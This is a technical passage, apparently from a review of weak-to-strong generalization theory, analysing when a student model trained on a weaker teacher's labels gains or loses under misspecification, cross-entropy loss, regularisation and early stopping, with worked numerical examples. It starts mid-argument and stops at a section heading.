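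The example does not test misspecification or non-convexity either. The paper notes that the student's class is convex. With this many features the class also contains every teacher, so a student with unlimited labels and a negligible penalty would copy its teacher and gain nothing. The misfit comes from having too few labels. In this example, the misfit falls as the student grows and the gain settles at its minimum value, which limits the paper's claim that larger students make gains easier to achieve.

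### Misspecification returns through the residual

A linear class with unlimited labels is a better test, because the exact gain is known. The student is then s = Pg. Every teacher that leads to this student has the same expressible part, Pg, but their inexpressible parts Qg can differ. The posterior mean teacher is therefore

ḡ = Pg + E[Qg | s]

where the last term is the average of Qg over all teachers that would produce this student. The distance between s and ḡ is the size of that average. So unless the student's risk is zero, the residual vanishes only if the part of the teacher that the student cannot express averages to zero.

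Good teachers do not meet this condition when the student is misspecified. Suppose the teachers are *unbiased* about the part the student cannot express, meaning that Qg averages to Qf for every student. The size of the average is then √A, and the residual is at least 2A. The exact gain follows from the formula of Li and Cai, gain = ‖Qe‖² − A. Since Qe = Qg − Qf, averaging over teachers gives

E[gain] = variance of Qg − A

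The variance here is the average squared distance of Qg from its mean. The student gains if the teachers' random errors about the inexpressible part are larger than the approximation error. If the teachers become more consistent but stay correct on average, the expected gain falls towards −A.

For example, in the town where f = 2u + v, the student can use only size, and the teacher is 4u + cv, where c is one of two equally likely values. The student is 4u for either value of c, with a risk of 5, so c cannot be inferred from the student.

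| Possible values of c | Average misfit | Residual | Guaranteed average gain | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.47 | none | −0.75 |
| −1 or 3 | 5 | 4.47 | 0.53 | 3 |
| −1 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the teachers' weights on location are correct on average. The consistent teachers harm the student, while the erratic ones produce a large gain. In the last row, the teachers' weights on location average to zero, so on average the teachers omit its effect, as the student does. The residual vanishes and the average gain equals the misfit only in this case.

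Even in the last row, the average obscures a possible loss. As before, the student gains 3 when c = −1 but loses 1 when c = 1, and a developer with a single teacher gets one of these outcomes rather than the average.

The paper suggests averaging several teachers' predictions as a practical substitute for the posterior mean teacher. This can improve a misspecified linear student by reducing the transmitted error. But if the teachers are unbiased about the part the student cannot express, averaging also removes the variance that produced the gain. With enough teachers, the student does worse than the averaged labels by A.

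## What changes with cross-entropy loss and with accuracy?

The results so far use squared loss, but classifiers are mostly trained with cross-entropy loss and usually judged by accuracy. The geometry behind the guarantee carries over to cross-entropy, though standard training only partly matches it. Accuracy doesn't follow this geometry, so guarantees about accuracy need different assumptions.

Suppose the task is now to predict whether a house will sell within a month. The target f is the true chance of a sale for each house, and the teacher g and student s each estimate it.

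### Bregman divergences

A *Bregman divergence* turns a smooth, strictly convex function ψ into a measure of how far one number is from another:

D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ψ′(q)(p − q)

This is the height of the curve ψ at p above the tangent drawn at q. If ψ(p) = p², it equals the squared distance (p − q)². If ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it equals the KL divergence between two yes-or-no forecasts:

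KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the teacher g gives a house a 0.5 chance of selling and the student s gives it 0.99, KL(g‖s) is 1.61 but KL(s‖g) is only 0.64.

The test cross-entropy of a model s is KL(f‖s) plus the entropy of f, which is the same for every model. The gain in test cross-entropy is therefore KL(f‖g) − KL(f‖s). Here and throughout, KL between two models is averaged over inputs.

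### A guarantee with the student's output first

Theorem 4.1 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju extends the misfit guarantee to Bregman divergences. It assumes that the class is convex and contains the target, and that training minimizes D(s, g), with the student in the first position. Then, apart from a technical condition that squared loss and KL both meet,

D(f, s) ≤ D(f, g) − D(s, g)

Their Corollary 4.2 applies this to classification. If the student minimizes KL(s‖g), its test cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's by at least KL(s‖g).

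The proof again depends on the sign of a cross term. Write logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) for the log-odds of p. For any three models,

gain = KL(s‖g) + E[(f − s)(logit(s) − logit(g))]

The factor logit(s) − logit(g) is the derivative of KL(s‖g) with respect to the student's probability s. The cross term is therefore the rate at which the training loss would change if the student moved in a straight line towards the target. As with squared loss, realizability and convexity keep that line inside the class, so the rate cannot be negative.

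Standard training minimizes KL(g‖s), with the labels g as the first argument. The derivative of this loss with respect to s is (s − g)/(s(1 − s)), which does not appear in the cross term, so minimizing the loss does not determine the cross term's sign.

If the class is convex but does not contain the target, the argument still works for any member h of the class, which leaves

gain ≥ KL(s‖g) + E[(f − h)(logit(s) − logit(g))]

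With squared loss, harm in a closed convex class never exceeds the approximation error A. Cross-entropy has no such limit, because log-odds can be arbitrarily large. Suppose half the houses are certain to sell, the other half are certain not to, and the student must predict the same probability for every house. Trained on true labels, it would predict 0.5, so A is 0.69. The teacher predicts 0.9999 for the houses that sell and 0.5 for the rest, for a risk of 0.35. The student that minimizes KL(s‖g) averages the teacher's log-odds and predicts 0.99 for every house. Its risk is 2.31, so the harm is 1.96, nearly three times A, and a more confident teacher would make it larger. Standard training would instead average the teacher's probabilities, so the student would predict 0.75 and the harm would be 0.49.

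*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proved the realizable result. For a misspecified student with a convex class, the bound in its Theorem 3 has an extra term of order √ε, where ε is the risk of the student trained on true labels. Like the squared-loss bound with its √A term, this bound is helpful only when the student is very close to realizable.

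They also compared the two directions on preference data, with GPT-2 models as teachers and students. Reversed KL produced the more accurate student in all 12 settings. Results are less consistent for the closely related *reverse cross-entropy*, which also swaps the two positions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, it beat standard cross-entropy in all six teacher-student pairs on a helpfulness dataset but lost in five of the six on a harmlessness dataset. Both papers measured accuracy, which Corollary 4.2 does not cover.

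### A logistic head is convex only in log-odds

A *logistic head* computes log-odds as a weighted sum of features and converts them to a probability. The average of two heads' log-odds is another weighted sum of the features, so the class of logistic heads is convex in log-odds. But Corollary 4.2 requires convexity in probabilities.

Suppose houses have a size score x of 1 or 3, and the head's log-odds are wx. A head with w = 0 gives a probability of 0.5 for both sizes. A head with w = log 3 gives 0.75 for x = 1 and 0.964 for x = 3. Averaging the two heads' probabilities gives 0.625 and 0.732, with log-odds of 0.51 and 1.01. No head in the class can produce this average, because every head's log-odds for the larger size are three times those for the smaller.

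Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy is to train a weighted average of the probabilities from k heads. Their Theorem 4.3 still assumes realizability and requires the heads' probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. Test cross-entropy then improves by at least KL(s‖g) minus an error of order 1/√k. With c classes instead of two, the error is of order √(c/k), so halving it takes four times as many heads.

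Mulgund and Pabbaraju varied k from 1 to 100 on four language datasets and two image datasets. The difference between misfit and gain shrank as k grew on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The remedy is also harder to optimize. Standard cross-entropy is convex in a single head's weights, so gradient descent can find the best fit, but the reversed loss over a mixture is not convex.

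### What standard training guarantees

Standard training of a logistic head has its own exact result, about a different risk. If the head has no penalty on its weights and the teacher's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every feature φ,

E[φ × s] = E[φ × g]

This condition defines the pseudo-true target for logistic regression. The average of each feature, weighted by the predicted probability, must be the same for the student and the teacher. If one feature is constant, their average predicted probabilities must also match.

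It follows that g − s averages to zero against every log-odds function the head can express. In a realizable problem, logit(f) and logit(s) are both such functions. The cross term in the identity for KL(g‖f) therefore vanishes, leaving

KL(s‖f) = KL(g‖f) − KL(g‖s)

So the student always improves on the teacher in the *reversed risk*, which takes the model as its first argument and the truth as its second. The improvement equals the loss that training minimized. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* also bounds this risk, but replaces the assumptions with a residual term.

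Test cross-entropy, however, depends on KL(f‖s), and a student can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Take the houses with size scores of 1 and 3, in equal numbers, and suppose the true chance of selling is 0.5 for every house. The head can represent this exactly with w = 0. The teacher gives the smaller houses a 0.90 chance of selling and the larger ones a 0.95 chance.

| | Smaller houses | Larger houses | Reversed risk | Test risk KL(f‖·) |
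|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| One head, standard training | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One head, reversed training | 0.88 | 0.997 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Mixture of heads, reversed training | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

With standard training, the reversed risk falls by 0.03, as the identity requires, but the test risk rises by 0.13. The head must give larger houses three times the log-odds of smaller ones, so it becomes overconfident about the larger houses, which test cross-entropy penalizes heavily. Training does this harm even though the problem is realizable, labels are unlimited and there is no regularization.

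Reversing the loss makes things worse if the student still has only one head, because its class is not convex in probabilities. A mixture of two heads is enough to reproduce the teacher exactly, so the student does no worse than the teacher but also no better, as with the convex hull in the previous section.

The guarantee on reversed risk is also uninformative when the true answers are certain, meaning f is 0 or 1. Any student or teacher that gives the wrong answer some probability then has infinite reversed risk. Many benchmarks have a single correct answer per question, so on those the guarantee cannot distinguish a good student from a bad one.

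### The extra term under misspecification

If the head cannot express the true log-odds, part of the cross term survives. With Q again denoting the part of a function outside the linear class, here the class of log-odds functions,

reversed gain = KL(g‖s) − E[(g − s) × Q logit(f)]

This has the same form as the squared-loss formula M − 2⟨Qg, Qf⟩, and the correction works the same way. Li and Cai analyze the squared-loss case and leave general losses as an open problem.

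To see the correction at work, return to the town with four kinds of house, and let the student use only size.

| | Large, central | Large, remote | Small, central | Small, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a sale | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perfect teacher | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Teacher with location backwards | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Student of either teacher | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

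With u = +1 for large houses and −1 for small ones, the feature average (the average of u times the predicted chance) is 0.2 for both teachers and for the student.

The misfit KL(g‖s) is 0.10 in both cases. With the perfect teacher, the correction is 0.22, so the student loses 0.12. With the other teacher, the correction is −0.22, so the student gains 0.32. The gains in test cross-entropy are −0.10 and 0.34, which have the same signs in this example.

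Logistic regression also differs from least squares, which gave the right coefficient on size in this town even without location. The true log-odds are 1.10u + 1.10v, but the logistic student learns 0.85u from perfect labels. Leaving out location makes the outcome harder to predict, so the student fits a smaller coefficient on size, which makes its predictions less confident.

### Bounds for any student

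The gain in test cross-entropy also has a simple exact form, which Yao and colleagues give as Proposition 1 of their paper on reversed KL. When each input has one correct answer, it is

gain = E[log(student's probability for the correct answer / teacher's probability for it)]

This holds for any class and any training method. It explains why harm is possible whenever the student moves away from the teacher, but a developer needs true labels to calculate it.

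Without true labels, the misfit still limits how much can change. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's test risk lies within

teacher's test risk ± C√KL(g‖s)

where C = (√2/γ) log(1/γ) and γ is the smallest probability that any of the models gives to any answer. The result needs neither realizability nor convexity.

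The range is wide. If γ is 0.1 in a yes-or-no task, C is about 33, so a misfit of 0.01 allows a change of up to 3.3, although no risk in such a task can exceed 1.76. A more direct argument gives a smaller constant. If two numbers are both at least γ, their logarithms differ by at most the numbers' difference divided by γ, and Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two models' probabilities to √(KL/2) on each input. Together these give C = 1/(γ√2), which is about 7 when γ is 0.1, so the same misfit allows a change of up to 0.71.

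Neither version determines whether the change helps or hurts. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, training for more epochs brought students' accuracy closer to the teacher's, and the accuracy of the largest student, GPT-2-XL, eventually fell below its teacher's 90.95%. They attribute this to overfitting the weak labels, and the upper bound does not rule out such a drop.

### Lower loss does not imply higher accuracy

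Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher probability, so it can improve while cross-entropy gets worse. Suppose a teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 90% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. Its accuracy is 90% and its cross-entropy is 0.10. A student that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every question has an accuracy of 100% but a cross-entropy of 0.51. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect loss and accuracy to improve together in practice, but note that their theorems do not guarantee it.

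When the model is misspecified, the classifier with the lowest loss can be very inaccurate. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) show in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that, for any convex loss, the linear classifier that minimizes the loss can have an error rate close to 100% even though another linear classifier makes almost no mistakes. They credit Long and Servedio with essentially the same result in 2008 for boosting, a method that builds a classifier step by step.

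Their example uses four points on a line:

| Position | Correct label | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | 5% |
| −0.1 | No | 45% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 45% |
| 1 | No | 5% |

A classifier that predicts "yes" to the right of zero is correct on 90% of inputs. But under logistic loss, each point at the ends affects the weight ten times as much as a point at 0.1 does. The 10% of inputs at the ends therefore outweigh the other 90%, and the best-fitting weight is negative. The trained classifier predicts "yes" to the left of zero and is correct only 10% of the time. This happens whenever the inner points are less than 1/9 from zero.

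These labels are all true, so the student in this example has a perfect teacher, which makes it the strong ceiling. Now suppose the teacher instead labels every point right of zero "yes", which is wrong for the end points. Its student learns the same rule, so both are correct 90% of the time. This student is far better than the one with the perfect teacher, because the weaker teacher's mistakes happen to remove the labels that a linear head cannot fit.

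Statisticians call a loss *classification calibrated* if reaching the lowest possible loss also gives the lowest possible error rate. Logistic loss has this property. But as Ben-David and colleagues point out, calibration compares the student with the best possible predictor, so it is relevant only if the student's class contains that predictor. If the class is misspecified, minimizing the loss within it may select a predictor with a poor error rate.

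A *margin* provides some protection. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, and a linear classifier with weights of length at most B classifies all but a share ν of them correctly, with scores at least 1 from the boundary. A student that minimizes *hinge loss*, which is zero for correct scores at least that far from the boundary and rises linearly otherwise, has an error rate below (B + 1)ν. No convex loss can guarantee an error rate below (B + 1)ν/2, or below 50% if that is smaller. With ν = 1% and B = 9, these bounds are 10% and 5%. For large B, the lower bound for logistic loss grows at the same rate as the one for hinge loss, while the one for squared loss grows with B². If the labels come from a teacher, these guarantees limit how often the student disagrees with the teacher, not how often it is wrong.

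Reverse cross-entropy behaves differently because it is linear in the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives each of the four points a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on its correct label. Minimizing the loss then maximizes the average probability that the student gives to the correct label. The best weight is positive and very large, which gives 90% accuracy. But the loss is no longer convex in the weight, and gradient descent from a weight of zero starts in the wrong direction and settles at about −0.65, where accuracy is again 10%.

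### Bounding classification errors directly

Lang and colleagues avoid the gap between loss and accuracy by counting errors directly. Their analysis does not assume that the class is convex or that it contains the truth. It assumes instead that inputs have *neighbours*, such as paraphrases of a review, and it uses two properties:

- A student is *robust* at an input if it gives the same answer to the input and its neighbours.
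- *Expansion* links the inputs that the teacher labels correctly to those it labels wrongly. Take any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs on which some student in the class is right and robust. If this set is a share p of all the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include more than a share cp of the wrongly labelled ones.

A robust student that classifies one review correctly also classifies its paraphrases correctly, including those the teacher got wrong. To copy the teacher's mistakes, the student would also have to misclassify many paraphrases that the teacher labelled correctly, which would raise its training error.

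Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues applies separately to the inputs with each true label. Let α be the teacher's error rate on them, which must be below one half, d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ the share of inputs where the student is not robust. If d and ρ are not too large,

student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, c is 0.9, and a fully robust student disagrees with the teacher 20% of the time, the student's error rate is at most 13%.

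Disagreement with the teacher raises this bound, whereas misfit raises the guaranteed gain in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. In their theorem, the student's class cannot express the teacher's mistakes that the student does not copy, while under this bound the class may be able to express them, but only by giving up robustness or fitting the correct labels less well.

Misspecification affects the bound through d and ρ. If no member of the class is both robust and close to the teacher's labels, d or ρ must be large, and the bound may give no guarantee. Expansion depends on which mistakes the teacher makes. If a teacher mislabels a whole category of inputs whose neighbours all belong to the same category, c is zero and the bound is no better than d + α, which holds for any student.

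Earlier results of this type required perfect robustness on most or all inputs, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Lang and colleagues extend their result to students that give most inputs the same answer as most of those inputs' neighbours, but this requires a stronger form of expansion.

The conditions were tested on film reviews. The teacher was a rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared in a review, and the student was a linear classifier on a frozen language representation. The table covers the reviews that the rule could label and reports the student's worst result from five runs.

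| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error rate | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted a gain on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where expansion was weaker, it could not rule out harm, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. The values of c were estimated by a random search for the set that expands least, so the true values could be lower and the bounds weaker. Measuring expansion also required true labels to separate the teacher's correct answers from its mistakes.

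## Can regularisation or early stopping cause harm in a realizable class?

Yes, both can cause harm. The original guarantee assumes that training returns the member of the class closest to the teacher's labels. Developers often deliberately prevent this by penalizing large weights or stopping training early, so that the student does not copy all of its teacher's mistakes. The student can then fail to learn the true function even when its class is convex and contains that function, and every label is correct.

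### The risk of a student that shrinks its predictions

Li and Cai describe these students with one formula, s = Tg, where T is the rule that turns labels into the student's predictions. They assume that T is linear, so doubling the labels doubles the predictions, and adding two sets of labels adds the corresponding predictions. Ridge regression satisfies this assumption if the developer fixes the penalty in advance, as does gradient descent from zero weights for a fixed time. Choosing the penalty or stopping time based on the labels breaks the assumption.

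The teacher's labels are g = f + e, so the student's error is

s − f = Tf + Te − f = Te − (I − T)f

Here I leaves a function unchanged, and (I − T)f is the part of the target that the rule removes even from true labels. Let B be its mean square, which is the student's risk after training on true labels. Squaring the student's error gives

student's risk = B + ‖Te‖² − 2⟨Te, (I − T)f⟩

For a projection, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier A + ‖Pe‖². For other rules, the error the student copies can either offset what the rule removes or increase the shortfall.

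This example again uses Li and Cai's learner, which halves every label, and a target of 1 for every input. Li and Cai consider teachers that predict 1 and 2, and the table adds two more teachers.

| Teacher's prediction | Teacher's risk | Student's prediction | Student's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 4/9 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 4/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
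| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The perfect teacher produces a student with a risk of 1/4, while the teacher that predicts 2 produces a perfect student. For the second teacher, B and ‖Te‖² are both 1/4 and the last term of the formula subtracts 1/2, so the risk is zero. B is therefore not a lower bound on the student's risk, and a student can do better with wrong labels than with true ones. The approximation error A is still a lower bound as long as the student's predictions stay in its class. But A is zero here and the perfect teacher still causes harm of 1/4, so the earlier result that harm never exceeds A also fails.

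### A penalty acts like a smaller class

The halving rule is ridge regression with a penalty of 1, since the h that minimizes (h − g)² + h² is g/2. A ridge student fits the labels best among all students whose squared weights sum to no more than its own, because any better fit among them would have a lower penalized loss. The ridge student is therefore an exact projection of the labels onto a smaller convex class, whose size depends on the labels.

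This explains the table. With the perfect teacher, the smaller class contains the constants from −1/2 to 1/2. The target is outside it at a squared distance of 1/4, which equals the harm. With the teacher that predicts 2, the smaller class runs from −1 to 1 and includes the target, so the original theorem applies and guarantees a gain of at least the misfit, which is 1.

The penalty in effect makes a realizable problem misspecified whenever it keeps the student's weights smaller than the ones the target needs. The developer cannot measure the target's weights, and so cannot tell from the student and its labels whether this has happened. Lowering the penalty can remove this kind of misspecification, though it would not help if the student lacked a feature the target needs. But with no penalty at all, the student would again copy any teacher in its class.

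### Directions that the student learns slowly

Ridge regression and early stopping do not usually shrink everything equally. We can divide a student's features into uncorrelated directions that training handles separately. In each direction, the student's coefficient is a times the teacher's, with a between 0 and 1. Let μ be the direction's strength, meaning the mean square of the predictions that one unit of weight produces. Then

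- ridge regression with penalty λ gives a = μ/(μ + λ);
- gradient descent in very small steps for a time t gives a = 1 − e^(−μt).

Both methods shrink weak directions most. If f and g now stand for the target's and the teacher's coefficients in one direction, that direction contributes

(1 − a) g [(1 + a) g − 2f]

to the gain. For a positive f, the contribution is negative when g lies between 0 and 2f/(1 + a). At a = ½ the teacher must exaggerate by more than a third before shrinking helps. At a = 0 it must exaggerate by more than a factor of two, which is the earlier condition for a feature that the student lacks. A slowly learned direction is therefore partly outside the class, as far as harm is concerned.

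The largest possible harm from one direction is f²(1 − a)/(1 + a). It occurs at g = f/(1 + a), so shrinking is most harmful when the teacher already understates the truth. This maximum rises from zero for a fully learned direction to f² for a missing one, where it matches the cap of A from the earlier sections. In the halving example, it is 1/3 and occurs when the teacher predicts 2/3.

The ideal a for each direction is f/g, or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if f/g falls outside that range. But a developer who knew these ratios would not need the teacher, and a single penalty or stopping time determines a for every direction at once.

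In the earlier town example, suppose the student can use both size u and location v, but its representation shrinks location tenfold relative to size. Gradient descent then learns location a hundred times more slowly than size. The teacher predicts 2u + v, and the true price is either 2u or 2u + v.

| Training time | Student | Risk if f = 2u | Risk if f = 2u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26u + 0.01v | 0.54 | 1.52 |
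| 5 | 1.99u + 0.05v | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.00u + 0.63v | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 2.00u + 0.99v | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher | 2u + v | 1 | 0 |

Both problems are realizable and have the same labels and student. Stopping at time 5 removes nearly all of the teacher's error if location does not matter, but if location does matter, it leaves the student with a risk of 0.90 even though the labels are perfect. Early stopping helps when the teacher's errors lie in directions the student learns slowly and the truth lies in directions it learns quickly, so it relies on an assumption about the target that realizability does not guarantee.

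### Random-feature networks

Medvedev and colleagues study a model in which this assumption holds. Teacher and student are two-layer networks with fixed random hidden weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has a limited number of units and learns from unlimited true labels, so its errors come only from its size. The student is infinitely wide and starts from zero. The target lies in directions the student can learn, so the problem is realizable. The student can also express the teacher and would copy it if trained to convergence, so all of its gain over the teacher comes from stopping early.

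They prove that, as the teacher grows, the student's risk can be as low as roughly the teacher's risk to the power 1.49 with ReLU units (partly under an extra assumption), and to the power 2 with linear units. Ignoring constants, if the teacher's risk is 0.01, the student's could be about 0.001 with ReLU units and 0.0001 with linear units.

The student's risk also cannot fall below a constant times R², where R is the teacher's risk. Suppose the target f has a mean square of 1 and lies in a single direction. The teacher g is the closest member of its own class to f, so its error is orthogonal to its predictions, which gives ⟨g, f⟩ = ‖g‖² = 1 − R. The teacher's component along f is therefore too small by R. Early stopping can only shrink this component further, so the student also falls short by at least R and has a risk of at least R². For general targets, Medvedev and colleagues prove a lower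 bound of three quarters of R².

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out when the student reaches this limit. Their inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and they split the target into *spherical harmonics*, which are polynomial patterns sorted by degree. There are about dʲ patterns of degree j, and the student needs a time of about d^(j+1) to learn them, so higher degrees take longer.

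A teacher with d^α units can learn patterns whose degree is below α. If the target has a single degree k below α, the teacher's risk is of order d^−(α−k). The student's risk depends on the highest degree j that it has time to learn:

- If j is below k, the student stops before it has learned the target, and its risk stays near 1.
- If j is between k and (α + k)/2, the student's risk is of the order of the teacher's risk squared.
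- If j is between (α + k)/2 and α, the exponent falls from 2 towards 1, following (3α − k − 2j)/(α − k).
- If j is α or more, the student has copied the teacher's errors, and its risk is of the same order as the teacher's.

For example, suppose the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁷ units, for a risk of order d⁻⁵. ReLU networks of this type learn only degrees 0, 1 and the even numbers. Up to logarithmic factors, the student's risk is then:

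| Highest degree learned | Student's risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | Severe harm |
| 2 or 4 | d⁻¹⁰ | Quadratic gain |
| 6 | d⁻⁷ | Smaller gain |
| 8 | d⁻⁵ | No gain in order of magnitude |

In the first row, stopping too soon causes harm even though the student's class contains the target and its training labels are almost perfect. The range of good stopping times is wide in this example, but a developer would need to know the target's degree to find it.

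Oliveira and Paquette prove these results for an explicit formula that approximates the networks' errors in high dimensions, and assume the approximation holds for ReLU networks. Their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions followed the formula closely. The bound from Medvedev and colleagues is weaker, and for a target of degree k it requires a teacher with more than d²ᵏ units instead of dᵏ. But it applies directly to the networks and doesn't need the dimension to grow.

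If the teacher cannot learn the target at all, because α is at most k, no stopping time helps. Even a small unlearned part can block most of the gain. For example, a target may be mostly of degree 2, with about 1/d of its mean square in degree 4. A teacher with d³ units learns the degree-2 part and misses the degree-4 part, so its risk is of order 1/d. The best student's risk is also of order 1/d, because the student can remove the teacher's errors on the degree-2 part, but the labels contain almost no information about the degree-4 part. The student could represent the whole target, so in this case the gap in the teacher's class limits the gain.

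Different parts of a target may also need different stopping times. With d⁵ units and a much smaller degree-4 part, the teacher can learn both parts and has a risk of order d⁻³. But by the time the student learns the degree-4 part, it is also copying the teacher's degree-4 errors. The student's best possible risk is of order d⁻⁵, which is larger than the d⁻⁶ that a quadratic improvement would give.

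These theorems exclude targets that contain odd patterns of degree 3 or more, because ReLU units without a bias term cannot express them. Adding such a pattern to the target would make the student and the teacher misspecified in the same way. Neither network would predict any of the pattern, so both risks would rise by the same amount and the gain would not change.

### When the teacher has already shrunk enough

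In these random-feature models, the teacher trains on unlimited true labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) instead studies a teacher with limited, noisy data and its own penalty. The teacher and student are both ridge regressions on the same d independent features, and the target is a linear function of those features with random weights. The student can therefore represent both the target and the teacher.

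With n noisy true labels, the best penalty for the teacher is

λ* = noise variance × d/n

If the teacher's penalty is λ* or higher, the student's risk is never below the teacher's, whatever penalty the student uses. This is proved in the limit where the numbers of features and labels grow in proportion.

With Gaussian noise and Gaussian weights, ridge regression with penalty λ* predicts the average of all possible targets, weighted by their probability given the data. No other prediction from the same data has a lower expected risk. The student's labels contain no information beyond the teacher's data, so at λ* the student cannot improve on the teacher's expected risk. Above λ*, the teacher understates the target, and a ridge student can only shrink the teacher's predictions further.

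When the teacher's penalty is below λ*, the student can improve on the teacher. Suppose the noise variance and the target's mean square are both 1, and the teacher has two labels per feature, so that λ* is 0.5. A teacher with no penalty has a risk of 1, the same as always predicting zero. A student with unlimited weak labels and a penalty of 1 halves the teacher's weights and has a risk of 0.5. This gain only partly makes up for the teacher's bad tuning, because a teacher with the best penalty would have had a risk of 0.41 without any student.

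The result also depends on how many labels the student has. With more labels than features, any small enough positive penalty produces a gain. With fewer, the student loses part of the teacher's signal, and it then gains only if its penalty lies within a middle range and the teacher's penalty is far enough below λ*. If the teacher's penalty is not that low, the student does worse than its teacher whatever its own penalty, even though the problem is realizable.

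A student can beat a perfectly tuned teacher if its penalty contains information about the target that the teacher's does not. Moniri and Hassani show this, again with a realizable target, for a student that penalizes some weights more than others in a pattern that suits the target. They suggest that better pretraining or a more suitable architecture could give a real student this advantage.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find a similar threshold for *scaling laws*, which describe how fast risk falls as training data increase. If risk falls as n to the power −½, for example, a better scaling law would have an exponent such as −⅔. Their teacher and student are random-feature networks with finite numbers of units, finite data and ridge penalties. If the developer tunes the teacher optimally, the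 student cannot improve the exponent. If not, the result depends on the teacher's main source of error:

- When random variation from noisy labels dominates, a student with a suitable size and penalty can always improve the exponent.
- When systematic error dominates, it can do so only in some settings.

In some cases the student reaches the best rate any method could achieve, even though its teacher's risk does not fall towards zero with more data. Wu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Ildiz and colleagues on linear regression without a penalty, where weak labels could lower the risk but not improve the exponent in its rate.

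This model comes closest to misspecification. The target can have infinitely many components, so a student with finitely many random units usually cannot represent it exactly. But the student's approximation error shrinks as it grows, which allows its risk to keep falling. The improved scaling laws therefore don't carry over to a student whose approximation error stays fixed, because its risk would level off at A or above.

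### Overtraining can undo an early gain

The models so far keep the student's features fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) lets the student learn its features. Each input in its classification problem has three patches, two with signals about the correct label and one with random noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard, and an input can contain only easy signals, only hard ones, or one of each. A hard signal can appear with either a plus or minus sign.

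The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which adds up its responses to the patches. The two signs of a hard signal cancel on average, so the teacher is right only half the time on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student has a layer of ReLU units, which can detect each sign separately. Some setting of its weights classifies every input correctly, so the problem is realizable, although the student's class is not convex.

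The student can learn hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds. The teacher labels most of these inputs correctly using the easy signal, so the hard signal usually appears with the right label. The student can then use the hard signal to classify inputs that contain only that signal, instead of reproducing the teacher's guesses. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student reaches a test error near zero while still disagreeing with many of its training labels.

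In their experiments, the gain disappeared when training continued until the student fitted all of its labels, with test error rising to about the teacher's level. The wrong labels have no consistent relation to the signals, so the student can fit them only by memorizing the noise in individual examples. Their theorem covers only the early gain, not this later rise in error.

With scarcer data, they prove that a student that fits every label, including the noisy ones, still classifies new inputs almost perfectly if it has more than a certain amount of data. With less than that, memorizing the noise ruins its predictions. Stopping before the student fits its labels would therefore lose nothing when data is above the threshold, but might not be enough below it, because the student has too few examples to learn the hard signals well.

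## What do experiments show about misspecification and harm?

A student can fall short because its model class can't represent something the teacher gets right (misspecification), because it copies the teacher's errors, or because training stops short of the best fit. Training on true labels removes the copied errors, but misspecification hurts the student even with unlimited true labels. Changing the loss, penalty or stopping time can affect a training problem even if the labels and model class stay the same. Few experiments vary the labels, model class and training procedure one at a time, so much of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

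### Misfit larger than the gain

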